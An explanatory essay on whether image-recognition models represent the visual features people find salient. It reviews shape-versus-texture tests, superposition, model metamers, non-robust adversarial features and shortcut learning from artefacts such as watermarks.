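# Perspicuity in Deep Learning Models of Images: Testing Whether Learned Representations Show the Features People Consider Salient

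## What perspicuity means for an image model

Perspicuity in a deep learning model of images is the degree to which the visual features people consider salient appear inside the model as parts people can recognise. A model that correctly identifies photographs of bicycles may rely on wheels and handlebars, on the tarmac under the bicycles, or on a grain in the image too fine for anyone to see. Its accuracy on familiar photographs does not show which of these it relies on, and the difference matters to anyone who has to rely on the model for unfamiliar ones.

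"Perspicuity" has no settled technical definition. In software engineering, *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (2023) uses it as an umbrella term for explainability, transparency, interpretability and several related qualities of a system. CPEC, a research programme on perspicuous computing that began in 2019, applies it to computerised systems that explain how they work. The *User Experience Questionnaire*, a survey for makers of interactive products, has a perspicuity scale for how easily people learn to use a product. None of these uses is specific to the layers of an image model. Using "interpretability" instead would not help much, because its definitions also differ. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reviewed the philosophical literature on the term and found one definition that requires people to be able to understand a system's operations and another that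 requires them to be able to extract relevant knowledge from the model. The definition in the opening sentence is therefore a working one.

### From pixels to units

A colour photograph typically enters an image model as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The model passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These new numbers are called activations, and a layer's activations for an image are its representation of that image. The final layer produces the model's output, such as a score for each of 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the outputs fit the training goal.

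A layer in a convolutional network slides many small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations with one value per position, known as an activation map. High values in the lower left of the map mean that the channel responds to something in the lower left of the image. AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, has 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network. Many of the experiments on shape and texture use one or both.

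A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Its layers update the tokens through attention, an operation that carries information from any patch to any other. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 tokens per image, and patches of 14 by 14 give 256. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares base-size transformers that hold 768 numbers per token. With 196 tokens, that makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph itself contains, and they are much harder to interpret.

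Nobody can inspect such a list whole, so researchers break it into units, which are elements of the representation that a person can examine one at a time. The obvious units are single neurons and, in convolutional networks, single channels. A unit can also be a direction, which assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer. Its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, f(x)·u, where f(x) is the representation of image x and u is the list of weights. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

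Researchers often call such units "features", which causes confusion. The essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* points out that researchers slip between two meanings: a thing in the world that a network detects and the mechanism in the network that detects it. From here on, "visual feature" always means a property of the image, such as a wheel or a fur texture.

The training objective also matters, because it determines what a representation is optimised for. Supervised models train on class labels, most often those of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised models, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, train without labels on an objective derived from the images themselves, commonly that two differently cropped or recoloured versions of a photograph should get similar representations. CLIP and SigLIP train on pairs of images and texts,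 so that the representation of a picture lies close to that of its caption. These four are called foundation models because they serve as general-purpose starting points for many tasks. Colin and colleagues found their units harder for people to interpret than those of a supervised model of similar size. A class label specifies the right answer for a photograph but not which visual feature should lead to it, and none of the three objectives in itself requires a model to have a separate unit for wheels.

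### Three ways to measure what people find salient

A salient feature is a visual feature that people name, look at or use when they judge an image. Researchers identify salient features in three ways, which may give different results.

One way is to record names. For *Network Dissection*, a method that matches units to concepts, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, whose labels include 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". This shows the limit of recording names, because the labels record what people have words for but not which word they would use first.

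Eye tracking records where people look. *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) describes a gaze map as the density of fixations, the points where the eye rests, at every location in the image. Gaze follows conspicuousness as well as relevance, because parts of a picture that differ from their surroundings also attract attention. An orange traffic cone beside a horse may draw the eye without helping anyone tell that the animal is a horse. Clicks cost less to collect and can substitute for gaze if people mark the region that matters to their judgement. The clicks that Colin and colleagues collected instead measure how well people understand a model's unit, since participants marked where they expected the unit to respond.

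The remaining method is to ask people which images look alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports that networks trained on demanding visual tasks learn representations that correlate well with people's perceptual judgements. However, a similarity judgement doesn't include the name or location of a feature, so this agreement doesn't show which visual features produced it.

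### Encoded, used and exposed

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used an automatic technique for transferring style between pictures to fill the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the resulting image a 63.9% score for "Indian elephant". The network could still represent the cat's shape, because a representation can contain information that doesn't change the output. A visual feature is *encoded* if it can be read out of the representation, *used* if it changes the output, and *exposed* if a recognisable unit carries it.

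A toy model with two neurons illustrates how the three differ. Let s be how strongly a cat's outline is present in an image, and let t be how strongly elephant skin is present. Code A stores the pair as (s, t), and Code B stores it as ((s+t)/√2, (s−t)/√2).

| Image | s | t | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Close-up of elephant skin | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
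| Cat outline filled with elephant skin | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both codes encode shape and texture. In code A, shape is the first number. In code B, shape is the sum of the two numbers divided by √2. For the photograph of the cat, this is (0.71 + 0.71)/1.41, which gives the correct value of 1. Texture is the difference between the two numbers divided by √2, here 0. A linear classifier does equally well on either code because each feature is a weighted sum of the code's numbers.

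Now suppose the model's score for "elephant" is 3t. The final layer needs weights of 0 and 3 on code A, and 2.12 and −2.12 on code B. Under both codes, the filled outline scores 3 and the photograph of the cat scores 0. Both models use texture but not shape, although both codes encode shape perfectly.

The difference is visible only when someone looks at the neurons one at a time. In code A, the first neuron responds to cat outlines and the second to elephant skin. In code B, the first neuron responds at 0.71 both to an ordinary cat and to a close-up of elephant skin, and a person who saw the images that activate it most strongly would struggle to say what they had in common. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated visual features. Individual neurons expose shape and texture in code A but not in code B. Comparing the distances between images would not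 reveal this, because they are the same in both codes. For instance, the cat and the elephant skin are 1.41 apart in each.

Trained networks show the same gap between what they encode and what they use. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often networks classify images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Among decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, a supervised ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.9% of the time and AlexNet 29.8%. The researchers then froze ImageNet-trained networks of both kinds and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape from the activations of a late layer. It was correct 66.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and 77.9% for AlexNet, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture, for which accuracy was 65.6%. Accuracy for shape fell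 in the layers after those, which suggests that the information is present until the classifying layers discard it.

Finding that a network encodes a property also shows little, because untrained networks encode some properties too. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran the same kind of read-out on networks with random weights. On images of large letters built out of small letters, the linear classifier identified both the large letter (shape) and the small one (texture) with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, against 4.3% for guessing. On a second set of images, which showed coloured and textured shapes, it identified colour perfectly. Training a network on one property made that property easier to read out, unless accuracy was already at its maximum, and made irrelevant properties harder to read out, though they stayed above chance.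 Even a useful property can become harder to read out. When shape and colour both predicted the label without error, colour remained almost perfectly readable in the trained AlexNet, but shape was less readable in some layers than before training.

These experiments allow only a single linear layer for the read-out. This restriction matters because the pixels contain every visual feature that a person can see in the picture. With a powerful enough decoder, all of them would count as encoded, so the term would be uninformative.

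Bau and colleagues tested whether real neurons look more like code A or code B. They took the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places and applied a random rotation, which turns a code like A into a code like B. The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, so the model can still tell apart everything it could before. But the number of distinct Broden concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The network's own channels therefore match more concepts than randomly rotated ones do, at least in this layer and for this list of concepts. Not all of the original channels are clear, though, since human raters had confirmed an interpretation for 194 of the 256.

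Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, doubts that the enterprise makes sense. He calls a model's internal states "non-concepts", meaning that they have no intuitive equivalent in the world, and draws on earlier work arguing that most of the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and little in single units. The rotation experiment counts against the strong version of this view, on which every direction in that space should be equally interpretable. It does not rule out a weaker version, that people may have no word for some of what a network encodes. That version is compatible with treating perspicuity as a matter of degree.

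### Recognisable units and salient features

Perspicuity requires both parts of the definition to hold. A unit is recognisable if people can tell what it responds to, even if that feature doesn't matter to them. Each part can hold or fail separately, so there are four possible cases.

| | People consider the visual feature salient | People do not consider it salient |
|---|---|---|
| **The unit is recognisable** | A unit that responds to bicycle wheels | A unit that responds to a photo agency's watermark |
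| **The unit is not recognisable** | A unit that responds to cats and to cars | A unit that responds to faint sensor noise |

Bau and colleagues show a real wheel unit from a network that classifies objects. The cats and cars come from an illustration in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), where a single neuron responds to both. People care about cats and about cars, but the neuron doesn't isolate either one. The two units in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

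Of the four units, the watermark unit is the most likely to mislead. Anyone who saw the images that activate it most strongly would name it in seconds, but no one sorting horses from goats thinks a watermark is relevant. A model made up entirely of such units could do very well on a test of whether people understand its units and still contain nothing they consider important. Salience also depends on the task. The watermark is the most salient feature to someone looking for stolen agency photographs, and a person asked to list everything visible would include it. A claim that a representation is perspicuous therefore needs to state both the task people had in mind and the measure of salience.

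### More features than neurons

Code B is awkward, but with two features and two neurons, some rotation restores code A. The superposition hypothesis describes a worse situation, in which there are more visual features worth encoding than neurons in a layer, and the network stores the features in overlapping directions.

A layer of two neurons can represent three features in directions 120 degrees apart: wheel at (1, 0), fur at (−0.5, 0.87) and beak at (−0.5, −0.87). An image with only a wheel gives the activations (1, 0). The read-out is 1 along the wheel direction and −0.5 along the other two, which a threshold at zero removes. An image with a wheel and fur gives (0.5, 0.87), and the read-outs for wheel, fur and beak are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold keeps the correct pair, but at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and every read-out is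 zero. The overlap does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together, which is plausible for wheels, fur and beaks.

This makes the individual neurons harder to interpret. The second neuron's activation, for example, rises with fur, falls with beaks and doesn't change with wheels. No rotation can give each feature its own neuron, because there are three features and only two neurons. Separating them requires more units than neurons. Researchers usually get these units from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a few active units from a large dictionary.

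Klindt and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They grouped the layer's activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a direction, and found that these directions scored higher than the neurons on an automatic index of interpretability. This is consistent with superposition, as they say, but it is weaker evidence for crowding than for mixing, because some directions would also score higher than the neurons in a layer like code B, where every feature could have its own neuron.

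In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine models with human participants and found that scale alone did not make neurons clearer. If crowding were the main obstacle, one might expect larger models to have clearer neurons because they have more of them.

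## Finding out which visual features the model relies on

Behavioural tests can show whether a model's answers depend on a feature, such as wheels or fur, without examining the model's internals. It helps to know this before searching a layer's neurons for that feature. The experimenter changes an image in a controlled way, shows it to the model and to people, and compares their answers. In these tests, a salient feature is one that people use to classify an image, whether or not they would name it or look at it. Most of the tests compare the influence of an object's shape with that of its surface texture.

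### Cue conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues first tested convolutional networks (CNNs) and people on images with little or no texture, such as black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks recognised far fewer of these than people did, but they had trained only on photographs and might have failed simply because the images looked unfamiliar. The researchers therefore turned to images that keep the look of photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the cat filled with elephant skin.

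The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was a crowd of the same object, such as a shelf full of bottles. They then used style transfer to combine the object shapes with the textures, producing 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly, so their errors on the combined images could not be due to source pictures they failed to recognise.

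Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Much of this gap comes from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted set had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that processes only nine by nine pixels at a time and so cannot relate distant parts of an object. Its top-five accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted ones.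 A network can classify much of ImageNet from small patches, so training on it doesn't force the network to learn whole shapes.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Suppose a model classifies 100 conflict images and chooses the shape class for 60, the texture class for 20 and another class for 20. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%, which excludes the 20 images for which it chose neither class. A much worse model that chose the shape class six times, the texture class twice and another class 92 times would also score 75%.

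Such failures are common in practice. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a large set of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the original conflict images. When the networks could answer with any class they had learned, they gave the shape class for 4% of the images on average and the texture class for 21%. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape answers made up 16% of all shape and texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second. The same networks therefore look much more biased towards texture when they can give any answer. In both cases, they gave neither the shape nor the texture class for at least half of the images on average, and those images have no effect on the score.

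Papers also compute the score differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the per-category scores. That median can differ a lot from the pooled score because, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes, the balance of shape and texture choices varies widely between objects. It is therefore safest to compare scores within a single paper.

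The human score of 95.9% doesn't separate a preference for shape from difficulty identifying the textures. Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of ten participants to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but those participants still chose shapes much of the time. They interpreted this as a sign of how strongly shape dominates human vision. Kim and colleagues later asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures in the conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. The low agreement on textures suggests that people also often couldn't tell what the texture was.

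### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three more objections to the conflict images and the way people responded to them. The supposed textures also contain colour and fragments of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains more texture than shape. The 16 icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

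Independent evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture from conflict images without changing the objects. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, and for ordinary networks the gain was about as large as that from training on repainted images.

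Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose a written category name from a list or pressed a button for "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

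| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer, class labels | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
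| Vision transformer, CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy when texture is reduced and almost three quarters when local shape is disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

### Why the two methods disagree

A toy model can produce both results. Its score for each class is the shape evidence for that class plus twice the texture evidence, and it predicts the class with the highest score. For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, "cat" scores 1 and "elephant" scores 2. The model predicts the texture class for every image of this kind, so its shape bias is 0%. If the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still scores 1 and every other class scores 0, so the prediction is correct and the suppression test shows no reliance on texture.

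Both findings are true of this model. Cue conflict tests measure which cue has more influence when the two disagree, and suppression tests measure whether the model can do without one of them. In most photographs the cues agree, so a model can lose one and still get the answer right. Calling a visual feature "used" because changing it affects the output is therefore incomplete without specifying the change and the images.

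The two papers also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contour of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by the curve of the neck would therefore be classified as texture-biased in the first study and as reliant on local shape in the second, but in neither as recognising the whole outline.

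The suppression test doesn't weaken its cues equally, either. Burgert and colleagues measured the effects of their alterations on 800 ImageNet photographs. By their measure, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape. The large drop in performance from shuffling may partly reflect that shuffling removes more of its cue. Shuffling also adds straight edges where tiles meet, and some modern training recipes blank out blocks of the image, which may prepare a network for shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both issues, and that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it.

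Some of the remaining differences depend on the scoring rule. A model's answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 0.5. If the model's most probable category is taken as its answer instead, ConvNeXt V2 retains 74.8% of its accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle, close to the 76.3% that humans retain, but the basic ResNet-50 retains only 36.1%.

The results also depend on the classes and the kind of images. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced. This was a bigger loss than in the 16-category test, perhaps because ImageNet includes many breeds and species with similar shapes. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A result from everyday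 photographs may therefore not apply to a model for tissue samples.

The evidence still supports a narrower criticism of the older CNNs, which is that they rely on small local patterns far more than people do, whether those patterns are called texture or local shape.

### How newer models score

The studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly test models from earlier years, and several replace the shape-bias score with an absolute measure of how well a model handles shape.

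Doshi and colleagues use visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles in different arrangements. For example, one arrangement shows a wolf and the other an elephant. Since both pictures contain the same local patterns, a model can tell them apart only by how the tiles fit together. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies both pictures correctly, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

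A vision transformer trained on class labels got 23.6% of the pairs right. A SigLIP transformer of the same size got 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly the same (76.4% and 75.0%). A DINOv2 model got 61.1%. The highest-ranked models, which approached human performance, were DINOv2 models and models trained with text, including SigLIP 2 from 2025. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers so that each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, its score fell sharply. This supports the view that the model combines distant parts of the image.

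The same study shows how shape bias can mislead. A model's shape bias rises if it gets better at using shape, but also if it gets worse at using texture. Training on repainted images raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Training a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to its input showed the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues built a different replacement, called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. Each image presents only one of the two cues. The score for an image is 1 divided by the correct class's rank among all the model's classes, so second place scores 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The model's sensitivity to a cue is its average score over the images that present it.

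The texture share of total sensitivity was 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, whereas its texture preference was 0.77 on cue conflict. Three OpenCLIP models and three DINOv2 models all showed a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one of the OpenCLIP models did on cue conflict. Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it gives the expected results for various training methods. This is weak support, because a test should help check whether those expectations are right. The shape images and texture images also come from different classes, so the balance between the scores may depend on which classes are easier.

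Results for models trained with text are more consistent. In the suppression test, the CLIP model was the closest to people overall. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a marked shift from texture to shape when language guided the training of image models, though on a small modified dataset. However, a model can use shape much as people do without having a recognisable unit for any particular shape, and Colin and colleagues found that the units in CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO models were harder to recognise.

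### Model metamers

Metamers allow a more open search than the tests so far, which all depend on someone deciding in advance which cues matter. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer. To make one, researchers record the layer's activations for a photograph, then gradually adjust the pixels of another image, usually random noise, until its activations nearly match. For example, if a layer stored only the sum of two pixels, (4, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3) would be metamers of one another because each adds up to 4.

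Metamers reveal a layer's invariances, the changes to an image that leave its representation the same. Every useful classifier has some. For example, it should still recognize a cat if the cat moves to the left or the light changes, as people do. To compare the model's invariances with people's, we can check whether two images that are equivalent for the model also look like the same kind of thing to a person.

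Feather and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers. Metamers from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy on them fell almost to chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. The researchers tried several remedies, including training on repainted images, blurring and self-supervised training. Training networks to resist malicious changes to images helped most, but no method eliminated the difference between people and networks.

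If a read-out, such as a linear classifier on a deep layer, detects a wheel in a photograph, it must also detect one in the photograph's metamer, because the activations are almost identical. Yet a person sees only noise in the metamer. The layer encodes the wheel in the sense that the read-out works on photographs. But almost the same activations can occur without a visible wheel, so the read-out is reliable only for images like those on which the researchers tested it.

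An enormous number of images can produce the same activations as the photograph. They do not all look like noise, and which ones a search finds depends on its method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that finds images much farther from the original photograph than metamers are. For late layers of standard networks, other networks acting as observers classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers.

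Some of the strangeness of metamers also comes from the quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But when the optimisation switched between several CNNs every few steps, it could produce natural-looking images that people might recognise, since an image optimised for several networks can't depend on the quirks of just one.

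### Predictive features that people cannot see

Metamers don't show whether the patterns that people can't recognise are useful. They might only reflect blind spots in the network that never matter for real photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns are useful. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

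Their central experiment goes as follows.

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a different class for it, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until a standard network classifies the photograph as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone.
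5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that networks trained on the new set classified new natural images well, even though a person would think the set was full of mistakes and expect a network to learn nothing useful from it. Whatever the networks learned about cats must have come from the slight alterations, and the same patterns must occur in real photographs of cats.

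*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the relabelling. With random labels, the visible content of a picture gives no information about its label, so only the non-robust features can help. With a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, the visible content does predict the label, but a network that had learned only the visible features would classify real dogs as cats in the final test. The networks learned from the non-robust features even under the fixed rule.

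In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from a training set. Networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The invisible features therefore contribute to ordinary accuracy. They are a problem for perspicuity in a way that blind spots are not, because part of what the model uses has no counterpart among the features people consider salient.

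Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes examples that exploit these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one set of weights. So fooling a network is not enough to show that it relies on a hidden feature. The stronger evidence is that a second network can learn the pattern and use it on new photographs.

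"Invisible" may also be too strong in some cases. Buckner discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did better than chance on most of the images. However, those experiments covered several types of adversarial image, and choosing the most likely label from a list is much easier than noticing the pattern unprompted.

### Real properties or artefacts of processing

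Buckner mainly asks whether these features are real properties of objects that human vision misses, like the ultraviolet markings on some flowers, or artefacts of the way a network processes images.

Buckner compares the second possibility to lens flare, the bright streaks and discs that strong light leaves in a photograph when it scatters inside the camera lens. The discs are not part of the scene, but they are useful for prediction because they depend regularly on where the light comes from. Someone could use them to work out that the sun was near the edge of the frame. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated predictive success, which alone doesn't show that a feature belongs to the object. He concludes that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts, like the knowledge of optics that lets a photographer recognise flare.

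Networks of different designs pick up the same non-robust features, which is evidence against each feature being a quirk of a single network. The features could still be artefacts, since different networks share many operations and learn from the same collections of photographs. In the same way, two cameras with similar lenses would both show flare.

If a model relies on a real property of a tumour that people can't see, that property should still be there when a hospital buys a new scanner, and doctors might want to learn about it. An artefact may disappear when the equipment or software changes, which may make the model less accurate. Relying on either makes the representation less perspicuous, but only relying on the artefact is a fault in the model. Watermarks and scanner marks are a simpler problem, because a person can see many of them once someone points them out.

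### Whether predicting people's answers shows shared features

Researchers often compare models with people by measuring how well the models predict human behaviour. One such measure is error consistency, which *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes as the extent to which a model and a person make mistakes on the same images. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues objected to this kind of evidence in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), arguing that a model can predict human responses well without using the features people use.

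Bowers and colleagues base their argument on the fact that features occur together in natural images. Suppose that 90 of 100 bicycle photographs show both clear wheels and tarmac, while the other ten show clear wheels on grass. A person who looks for wheels recognises all 100 bicycles. A model that relies on tarmac recognises 90, so it agrees with the person 90% of the time even though they use different features. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, but photographs of bicycles on grass and of tarmac with no bicycle would. Bowers and colleagues want models to be tested with experiments of this sort.

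A similar worry applies to the filtering result named in that 2026 title. If removing fine detail from images makes a model behave more like a person, this may be because the model has lost a cue that people don't use. It may be no better at using the cues that people do use.

*MindSet* (2024), by several of Bowers's collaborators, adapts classic psychological experiments for neural networks. One of its tests rearranges the parts of a silhouette, which makes objects harder for people to recognise but has little effect on the networks. The networks seem to rely mostly on local pieces of the outline, which are still present after the rearrangement.

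Two published replies accept much of the diagnosis but draw different conclusions. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) holds that a successful model has to predict and explain both controlled experiments and ordinary observations, so prediction remains a proper goal. It also objects to treating the failures of current networks as permanent, since the networks change quickly. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), by contrast, argues that networks were moving further from human visual strategies as they became larger and more accurate, and that fixing this requires different training data and learning algorithms.

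The objection is logically sound, as the toy example shows. Whether networks in general fail controlled experiments is an empirical question, and the evidence has shifted since 2022. The visual anagrams are the kind of controlled experiment Bowers and colleagues had in mind, because only the arrangement of the tiles changes. The best models now perform nearly as well as people on this test, although it covers only nine kinds of animal.

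## Checking for artefacts in how the images were presented to the model

A model can also rely on input artefacts, which are properties of how an image was taken, marked, processed or framed, not of what it shows. A photograph may carry an agency's watermark, an X-ray may carry the mark of the hospital that took it, and any image file may hold traces of a particular camera or compression setting. If an artefact predicts the label in the training data, a model can use it as a shortcut, but the shortcut fails when the artefact no longer predicts the label.

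Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

### How an artefact comes to predict the label

The link usually comes from how people collect images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs in PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 object classes, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and its horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Backgrounds create the same kind of link. The winning method in the PASCAL VOC competition recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails.

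In medicine, a hospital that treats sicker patients supplies more of the diseased scans, so any mark that identifies the hospital predicts disease. Other artefacts appear because a doctor suspected or treated the disease. A dermatologist is more likely to draw on the skin around a mole, or lay a ruler beside it, if the mole looks dangerous. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings, chest drains, the left and right markers on X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner among the documented shortcuts.

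An invented example shows why training favours such cues. Among a hospital's scans, the true sign of a disease appears in 80% of the diseased ones and 20% of the healthy ones. A marker appears in 95% of the diseased scans and 5% of the healthy ones. A rule that calls a scan diseased whenever the sign is present is right for 80% of scans, but the same rule using the marker is right for 95%.

A model could use both cues, but doing so would not make it more accurate. If the sign and the marker occur independently within each group, the scans divide as follows.

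| Marker | Sign | Diseased scans | Healthy scans | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 380 | 5 | 99% |
| Present | Absent | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| Absent | Present | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Absent | Absent | 5 | 380 | 1% |

In every row, the marker determines the best guess, and the sign changes only how confident the model should be. At another hospital, where half of each group carries the marker, the marker rule gets 250 diseased and 250 healthy scans right, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The sign rule is still 80% accurate if the sign is as common there.

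*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) notes of the horse watermark that when a cue separates the training images well, the model has no information to indicate that the cue would be unwanted later.

### The horse watermark

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses in the PASCAL VOC images with high accuracy. The researchers computed heatmaps, which mark the image regions that contribute most to an output. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. The tag had long gone unnoticed in the collection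 of 9,963 images.

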